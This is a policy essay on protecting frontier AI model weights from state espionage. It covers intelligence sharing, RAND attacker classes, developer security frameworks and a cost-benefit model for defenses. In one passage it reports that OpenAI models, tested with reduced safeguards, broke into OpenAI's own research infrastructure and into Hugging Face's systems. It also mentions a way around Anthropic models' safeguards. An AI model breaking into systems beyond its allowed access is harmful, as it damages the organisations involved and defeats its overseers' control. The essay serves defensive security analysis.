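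In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA also published an unclassified advisory on Chinese copying of American models through their outputs, a method called distillation. Agencies can discuss this method without exposing a spy because the copier has to send questions to the developer's own service, which leaves much of the evidence in the company's records. Small developers and cloud companies can read the advisory as easily as the largest laboratories can.

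Defenses against distillation do little to protect the weights, however. A company can limit suspicious accounts and look for patterns in their questions, but a thief who wants the weights has to reach a protected system or someone with access to it. In October the NSA center and other agencies issued guidance to help organizations prepare for and manage AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). The guidance is useful to a developer even if it knows little about its attackers.

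### A sharing center still on paper

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. DHS was to set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that the administration was making progress on an AI information-sharing center but had no timeline. He described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government does not appear to have launched the center since. CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon, and Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was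 missing from public discussion of the task force in November. Both make a quick launch less likely.

One objection to the AI-ISAC is that existing groups can do its work. Andersen acknowledged the risk of duplicating what companies already have, but wanted to avoid a weak center that would lead the industry to build "a separate, parallel group". Developers have their own channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, share information about threats, flaws and new AI capabilities that bear on national security or public safety.

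The objection is strongest for threats that AI poses to other industries. The action plan called for the center to share information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", but the electricity and banking centers could warn their own members about AI-written malware. The objection is weaker for theft from AI developers. A utility's experience with intruders can help an AI laboratory somewhat, but few utilities have to protect a file that a foreign state could copy and use immediately. The Frontier Model Forum is better placed to compare such cases, though its members can share only what they have noticed themselves. An AI-ISAC would add the most if agencies gave it intelligence that developers could not collect.

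There is also a push to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services. The designation could also strengthen a developer's case for clearances through DHS, whose program serves operators of critical infrastructure. But the limits GAO found in transport would probably remain, and a cleared employee could still wait years for a useful classified briefing.

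### Sharing defenses, setting standards or building a center

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, which Beers wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025, suggests a partial way around the secrecy problem. Beers accepts that sharing some intelligence would reveal sources or methods, but notes that agencies have long experience of running facilities at different levels of cybersecurity. Agencies could teach developers how they protect these facilities without describing who attacks them.

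An agency's rules for a classified network already reflect its judgment about likely attackers, so a developer given those rules would not have to design defenses from a threat report. But government networks do not usually take queries from millions of outside users. CSET recognizes that models are hard to protect while untrusted users have access to them, and expects that defending weights against state attackers could take years. Government practice may therefore be better suited to storing weights and vetting staff than to securing the systems that serve customers.

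CSET also describes a working classified arrangement in which the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET wants CAISI and the national laboratories to keep using classified data in similar tests for chemical and biological risks. The government can use classified information on the developer's behalf and report only a conclusion, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for plant owners. However, these tests examine what users might do with a model and don't cover the risk that a spy might steal it.

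RAND, a research organization, treats intelligence sharing as one part of a larger choice. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They then rated four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who would take part | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
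|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration, including shared intelligence | Companies that choose to take part | Low | Low |

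These ratings are the researchers' judgments. Voluntary collaboration scores low because it helps only in selected areas and each company decides what to do with the help. Intelligence would still be useful under RAND's strictest approach, which would require developers to protect their models against state attackers. Officials could hardly set that requirement well without intelligence on what such attackers can do. RAND suggests creating an institute in the Commerce Department to administer this approach. The institute would probably depend on reports from the intelligence agencies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. It would supervise far fewer companies than most regulators do, so it could discuss its assumptions with each one.

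The government's voluntary accord with six AI companies is closer to RAND's standards and audits than to intelligence sharing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their controls are due a month later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but needs a description of the attacker to judge whether those rules would stop a foreign intelligence service. The minimum standards could include one, but since they deal with internal controls, they might just as easily omit it.

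Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI and a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent body for classified exchange, called the AI Threat Fusion Center. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) criticizes the partnerships in NSPM-11 as ad hoc and focused on cyber threats. The center would have its own cleared staff, secure rooms and classified computers. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous prompts and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Agencies would provide intelligence and run classified tests of models.

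Hersman expects clearing company staff to remain slow, and under Hersman's plan the cleared group would stay small and consist only of US citizens. A few experts would have regular access, others would attend one-time briefings on sensitive subjects, and everyone else would rely on tearlines. The citizenship requirement is a serious limit because, as NSM-25 acknowledged, the industry depends heavily on scientists and engineers who moved to the United States. For example, the person who designed a laboratory's system for storing weights might be unable to read a report on how to break into it.

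Legal risk is another obstacle to sharing. A developer that passes on a finding about weapons could violate export controls, so its lawyers may prefer not to share it. Competitors that pool information may also face antitrust complaints. Hersman suggests legal protections like those in the 2015 information-sharing law, and a center that combines the companies' anonymized data so that they do not exchange it directly.

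The center would prioritize chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, starting with biology. A developer would learn how weapons programs might use its models, which would help it design safeguards. It might learn much less about how a state would steal the model weights. The same rooms and cleared staff could also be used to brief developers on theft, but only if someone gave the center that task.

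### When the government and a developer fall out

Voluntary arrangements depend on companies' relations with the government, and NSPM-11 makes some of the help conditional. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum combines offers such as threat intelligence with penalties in government contracts. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts for national security systems, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval.

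Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, and the section lists "threat intelligence sharing" among the possible reasons. The drafters evidently saw that ending a contract could cut off intelligence too, but left each agency to decide whether to prevent that. Agencies must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Section 4(c) does not require a partner to have a contract, so a company that lost its contracts could in theory still receive help. But it might lose its sponsor for a facility clearance and its eligibility for the NSA's free contractor services.

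Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how such a break might happen. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

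In a comment, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sided with the government on the restrictions. But CNAS (2026) also attributed the dispute to a lack of shared context, because AI laboratories do not understand classified threat intelligence and the government does not understand how AI fails. If that is right, a dispute that reduces contact between them would make another dispute more likely.

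In another dispute, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. Hersman writes that Anthropic contested the decision, saying it was prompted by a narrow way around the models' safeguards, and restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman thinks the government's conduct seemed punitive and arbitrary and damaged trust. After this, a developer may hesitate to tell an agency about a weakness in its own model. Hersman therefore wants firewalls to stop officials from using information shared by companies to punish them.

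These disputes have not ended contact with the government. Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after losing in the appeals court. It was also among the companies that briefed the NSA on encryption, although the NSA is part of the department that had designated Anthropic a risk. But in those briefings the government was seeking information from Anthropic, so they are weak evidence that a company in dispute would still receive intelligence. Nuclear plant owners have more secure access to threat information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells them what attackers to prepare for because they hold a license, and an owner disputing a violation still gets the same threat description as other owners.

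## Whether AI developers can set realistic attacker assumptions on their own

Nuclear plant owners receive an official description of the attackers they must stop, while AI developers have to write their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found measures to protect model weights in 11 of the 12 safety policies that companies had published. The policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI differ in how clearly they describe who might steal the weights.

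### The attackers that three developers plan for

Anthropic and Google both refer to a scale from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by what they could put into a single operation:

| Class | Type of attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, up to $10,000 |
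| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, go with the classes. A company at SL4, for example, could probably stop most OC4 operations.

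According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which it first applied to a released model in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic tested whether these protections were strong against "non-state attackers". The protections also covered state programs that use broad, untargeted methods, but not a state that specifically targets the company.

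According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the only insiders ASL-3 explicitly excluded until May 2025 were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. It reasoned that the main danger from ASL-3 models was many people using them without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a technique for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

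Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. The defense should match the "strongest plausible threat actors" outside a credible safety regime. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone. Its own plan for the automation threshold includes ambitious research on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers.

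Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The framework recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for those that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers.

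Google also defends stopping at 2+ on the grounds that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to carry out an OC3 theft. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but expects automated defenses and society's adaptation to limit the damage. It therefore judges that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

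OpenAI's attacker assumption is the hardest to establish. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, promises protection against "external and internal adversaries" and requires regular reviews of the company's threat models, but doesn't publish those models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists controls such as encryption, staff screening and approval by several people, but also doesn't name a class of attacker. OpenAI writes there that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", but makes no similar statement about states that might steal its weights.

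In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest capability threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework since, so outsiders cannot tell which attackers Astra's protections are meant to stop.

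Anthropic and Google base their exclusions on the harm a thief could do and the cost of stopping one, and neither cites a lack of intelligence. A classified briefing about bribed employees would therefore not necessarily have changed Anthropic's decision in 2025, but a briefing on what a foreign state planned to do with stolen models might have, because it would bear directly on the harm.

These frameworks also set a minimum for catastrophic risks. Google writes that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, and every developer has commercial reasons to protect its weights. The companies' private assumptions about attackers may therefore be stricter than the published ones.

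### How RAND built its scale

RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final version in 2024. Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They also described example defenses for each security level.

The report is unclassified, but some of its advisers had known a great deal of classified information. Nevo and colleagues thank Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Anne Neuberger, who once led the agency's cybersecurity work. They also thank Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, who held senior security posts at Anthropic and Google Cloud. Former officials cannot share classified information, but their experience can help researchers avoid unrealistic assumptions. The report doesn't show how much the advisers' input changed it, and not all of the experts supported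 all of its conclusions.

The resource figures are round numbers, but the budget rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5. A developer that knows only that "a state" may attack it therefore still knows little about how capable an attacker to assume.

Later work has mainly refined the defenses and extended the scale to other assets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five classes to the techniques behind AI progress and finds 44 attack routes. These techniques are harder to contain than weights because a spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 building for running trained models, with one-way data links and strict separation between systems. RAND says it could be built today with proven technology.

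The most ambitious attempt to define the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a nonprofit task force. It describes attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art", so public evidence cannot fully describe them. The task force has drawn on more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

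Some defenses work even if nobody knows how the attacker will get in. The standard's chapter on *Security Architecture* calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. If the only link out carried one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days, whether the thief used a stolen password or an unknown flaw. The company would still have to notice the traffic, and serving customers from that area would be difficult.

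### Seven attributes of an attacker

A class such as OC4 combines several attributes, and the public knows much more about some of them than about others.

AI developers can use public evidence to roughly estimate how much money and how many people an attacker has. The US intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 was $52.6 billion for one year. In 2024 someone posted internal files, including contracts and staff complaints about pay, from I-Soon, a Chinese company that sells hacking services to state agencies. Together the leaks suggest that a major state can afford a very expensive operation and also buys cheap ones. Neither leak shows how many people are now targeting AI companies. A foreign agency's staff lists or budget requests might, but only another intelligence service is likely to have those.

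Any capable attacker may know of undisclosed software flaws. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon, for example, has exploited one in network management software. According to OpenAI, the AI model Astra can also find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, during tests with reduced safeguards, broke into parts of its own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A criminal group with a similar model could have tools that RAND's scale associated with states.

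Developers should assume that an attacker can break any single product, and design their networks so that breaking one is not enough for an attack to succeed. An agency may know which product a foreign service can break this month. A warning would be valuable because the developer could fix or disconnect the product, but it wouldn't change the network's design much.

**Tampering with suppliers** has well-known precedents. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that about 18,000 customers installed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the NSA intercepted shipments of network equipment and implanted surveillance tools before delivery. There is much less public evidence on whether a foreign state can alter the specialized chips and networking equipment in AI data centers, or has already done so. *Accelerating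 AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, lists secure hardware supply chains among the neglected areas that need government funding. Intelligence about this threat could affect whether a developer replaces its suppliers or takes apart everything they deliver, both of which are expensive.

**Recruited insiders** are a documented problem. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Security teams can test their controls against this method.

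*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws partly on the *Financial Times*, reports what Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November 2026. The company said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. This is enough reason to include insiders in any serious assumptions about attackers. An intelligence agency might know which employee a foreign service has approached, or what sort of person it looks for.

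Evidence on **close physical access** is sparse. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, which suggests that somebody got inside, but this is little evidence of whether a state could read the weights from faint signals that leak out of a data center. ICD 705, the government's directive on rooms for the most sensitive intelligence, covers both access and stray signals, so officials evidently consider such eavesdropping worth the cost of preventing. *Security Architecture* borrows from the directive but notes that AI data centers may need an updated version.

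Developers can use public cases to set the minimum **patience** they assume an attacker has. Hackers stayed in the Littleton utility's network for more than nine months before the FBI called, and nobody knows how long undetected operations can last. Some precautions, such as storing logs out of an intruder's reach and regularly replacing passwords and keys, cost little more for a long intrusion than for a short one. A spy who takes a job and waits five years for promotion is harder to stop, and an intelligence agency might be the only outsider aware of such a plan.

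An OC5 operation differs from an OC4 one in the priority the state gives the target, which is the hardest attribute to judge from outside. The Biden administration said that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted American advances in AI. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state-backed threats, told the *Financial Times* that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Both statements are plausible, but neither shows that a foreign leader has ordered an intelligence service to get one company's weights by the end of the year.

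A state may save its rarest methods, such as an agent who has been in place for a long time or a flaw it can exploit only once, for its most important targets. Its priorities can also change without leaving a trace on the target's network. A government that intercepted an order could learn of the change at once, while a developer might learn of it only after the operation had begun.

### What developers can learn for themselves

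Developers have started to hire people who used to do this work for the government. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, is on its board. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

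Former intelligence officials who join AI developers know how foreign services recruit employees and which precautions the government takes seriously. They can apply this experience to office layouts, vetting and access rules without revealing secrets. OpenAI, for example, has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices. But former officials must still protect classified information, so they cannot cite a secret report in an argument about the budget. Their knowledge also goes out of date. A description of how a service recruits may stay accurate for years, but Paul Nakasone left the NSA in early 2024 and wouldn't automatically know which companies China has prioritized since.

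Developers also have evidence that no government agency routinely collects, such as login records, job applications and suspicious use of their models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Security* page announced that the company had disrupted a coordinated campaign to copy its models using their answers. Such records are good for detecting people who use ordinary means of access, but they may contain nothing about a chip that someone altered before delivery.

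Six companies now share some of this evidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an exchange that covers suspected attackers, how they attack and technical indicators. Members may use the information to build profiles of attackers, which could form part of their assumptions about what attackers can do. The Forum says the exchange's first year led to concrete security improvements, but gives no examples. In May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

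Pooling helps when several companies have each noticed part of the same campaign, as the pipeline operators had in 2012, but it can't reveal an operation that none of them noticed. AI developers also have a shorter history as targets than the large defense contractors whose own data would have caught 50 of 52 malicious incidents without the NSA's data.

Outsiders have written demanding attacker assumptions without official access to threat intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes highly capable states and sophisticated insiders among the attackers that AI data centers face, which goes beyond what ASL-3 covered. A developer needs no secret information to assume that a leading state will try to steal its models. Deciding how much to spend on defending against that is harder, especially if competitors spend less. Anthropic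 and Google both say that strong security does much less good if only one company adopts it. A government briefing would not remove that disincentive, but it might make a board less willing to give in to it.

### When a secret would change the decision

A hypothetical example shows when threat intelligence would be worth having. Suppose a developer would lose $2 billion if a state stole its weights. It is considering a $50 million program to detect and limit insider theft and a $400 million program to secure its hardware supply chain. Each program would halve the expected loss from the attack method it addresses.

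A control is worth buying if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the attacker can and will use the method, r is the share of the loss that the control prevents, L is the loss, and C is the cost. With r = 0.5 and L = $2 billion, the expected saving is $1 billion times p. The insider program therefore pays if p is above 0.05, and the hardware program pays if p is above 0.4.

Suppose public evidence puts p somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 for both methods:

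| Value of p | Expected saving | $50 million insider program | $400 million hardware program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $200 million | Buy | Don't buy |
| 0.4 | $400 million | Buy | Breaks even |
| 0.6 | $600 million | Buy | Buy |

The developer should buy the insider-threat program regardless of what an agency might tell it, and waiting for a clearance would only leave the model weights exposed for longer. Classified intelligence could, however, change the decision about hardware.

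The same figures give an estimate of that intelligence's value. If every value of p between 0.2 and 0.6 is equally likely, the hardware program breaks even on average. A developer that learned the true value would buy the program half the time, with an average net gain of $100 million in those cases, and would otherwise keep its money. Knowing p is therefore worth $50 million on average, before subtracting the cost of getting the intelligence.

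The developer doesn't need the underlying report to get that benefit. For this decision, it only needs an official to say whether p is above or below 0.4. The agency could keep its source and the details of the operation secret, though the developer would have to trust the agency's judgment.

The result also depends on the other numbers. If the loss were more than $4 billion, the hardware program would be worth its cost even at p = 0.2, and if the loss were less than about $1.3 billion, the program would not be worth its cost even at p = 0.6. Better intelligence about p would not change the decision in either case, as long as the public range was right. A company may also count only its own loss, although a stolen model could harm many other people. Including that harm could justify the program without any secret information.

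Attackers also adapt. A state that can't tamper with the hardware might bribe an employee instead, so the hardware program could prevent less of the loss than it seems to. If r were only 0.2 and the loss were $2 billion, the program could not pay for itself, because p would have to be above 1.

A more basic weakness of the calculation is that no one can estimate p for a method that no one has thought of. The public range could also be wrong if it rests only on detected operations. Intelligence may be most valuable when it adds a method the developer had never considered, and neither the developer nor the agency can estimate that value beforehand.

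### A government-written threat statement

An agency could read the intelligence and write a capability assumption for developers, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does for plant owners. For an AI laboratory, an invented version might read:

- One employee with access to the weights works for the attacker.
- The attacker can exploit an unknown flaw in any one product on the network.
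- A supplier has altered a small number of components before delivery.
- The attacker can stay hidden for two years.

An engineer could design defenses from this description without knowing which country it described or where the information came from. It would also settle the hardware decision in the invented example, at least if the government had included the altered components based on evidence rather than as a precaution.

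Parts of such a system already exist. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, compares threats to AI data centers with gaps in their security. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 standard, and a data center security framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers can learn a good deal about defenses from these public projects. A protected annex could add details about the attacker, as the NRC's guides do for its public rule.

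The nuclear model would need changes because its exclusion for attacks by an "enemy of the United States" would leave out the attackers that matter most to AI developers. The British approach fits better because it divides responsibility by the attacker's capability rather than identity. But armed police can reinforce a nuclear site, and it is less clear what the government would do if a developer faced an attacker more capable than it was responsible for stopping. The government might monitor the developer's network or disrupt the attacker's servers abroad, and either would require an agreement before the attack.

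The statement would also have to keep up with the technology. The NRC did not revise its main protected guide for power plants between 2007 and 2022, whereas Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026 alone. An agency could review the statement every six months and issue corrections between reviews, but it would need staff able to do this. It would still have to send separate warnings, because a document that developers use to plan buildings cannot follow every change in a foreign state's priorities.

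Commercial pressure is another risk, because developers could argue, as the nuclear industry did, that some attacks are too expensive to defend against. A government worried about falling behind China might agree and leave those attacks out of the statement. Readers would then have the same trouble as plant managers in telling why an attribute was missing. The agency could reduce this problem by separately listing the attributes that developers need not defeat.

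Secrecy is harder to manage with AI developers than with nuclear plants, because information about one method of altering AI chips might come from a single source, which sharing it could expose. The government could describe the threat more broadly, but if the description were broad enough to protect the source, developers would learn nothing they didn't already assume.

A description of the attacker would also have little effect if nobody checked whether companies could stop that attacker. In its study of other industries, RAND found that successful security regimes also need capable institutions, verification and enforcement. OpenAI accepts part of this in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Accepting an official description of the attacker, and regular mock attacks based on it, would be a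 larger step for a company.

Even with these problems, a threat statement suits design decisions better than raw intelligence. Many more people could use it. It would also give all developers the same starting point, which would make it harder for a developer to justify planning for weaker attackers by saying that its competitors do.

### Staff from many countries

The people who design an AI laboratory's defenses may come from a dozen countries, but US rules reserve security clearances for citizens. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get a limited access authorization, but only up to Secret and for a specific purpose. Developers would most want intelligence on a foreign spy agency's sources and plans, which is often classified above Secret.

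If only US citizens were cleared, their colleagues would have to make changes without knowing why. A developer could move all the sensitive design work to citizens, but that might exclude the engineers best suited to it. US employment law also generally bars companies from favoring citizens in hiring, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Many staff at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would need clearance from the British government and permission to read American material.

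A threat statement would avoid some of these problems only if the government kept it unclassified. A protected but unclassified category for AI, similar to the Safeguards Information that nuclear plants use, could let a foreign engineer read the statement after a background check, although investigators would find it harder to check someone who had spent most of their life abroad. Congress would probably have to create the category and decide how to punish leaks.

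Developers already restrict their own secrets in a similar way. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to share unredacted reports on its models' risks with at least 200 employees, rather than everyone with its regular internal clearance. A group that size could include the engineers who design the network, the managers who buy the hardware and the executives who pay for both. An agency might hesitate to trust 200 people at each of several companies, some of them citizens of the countries it was warning about. It could tell the whole group what to assume an attacker can do, and tell only a few cleared employees which state those assumptions were based on.
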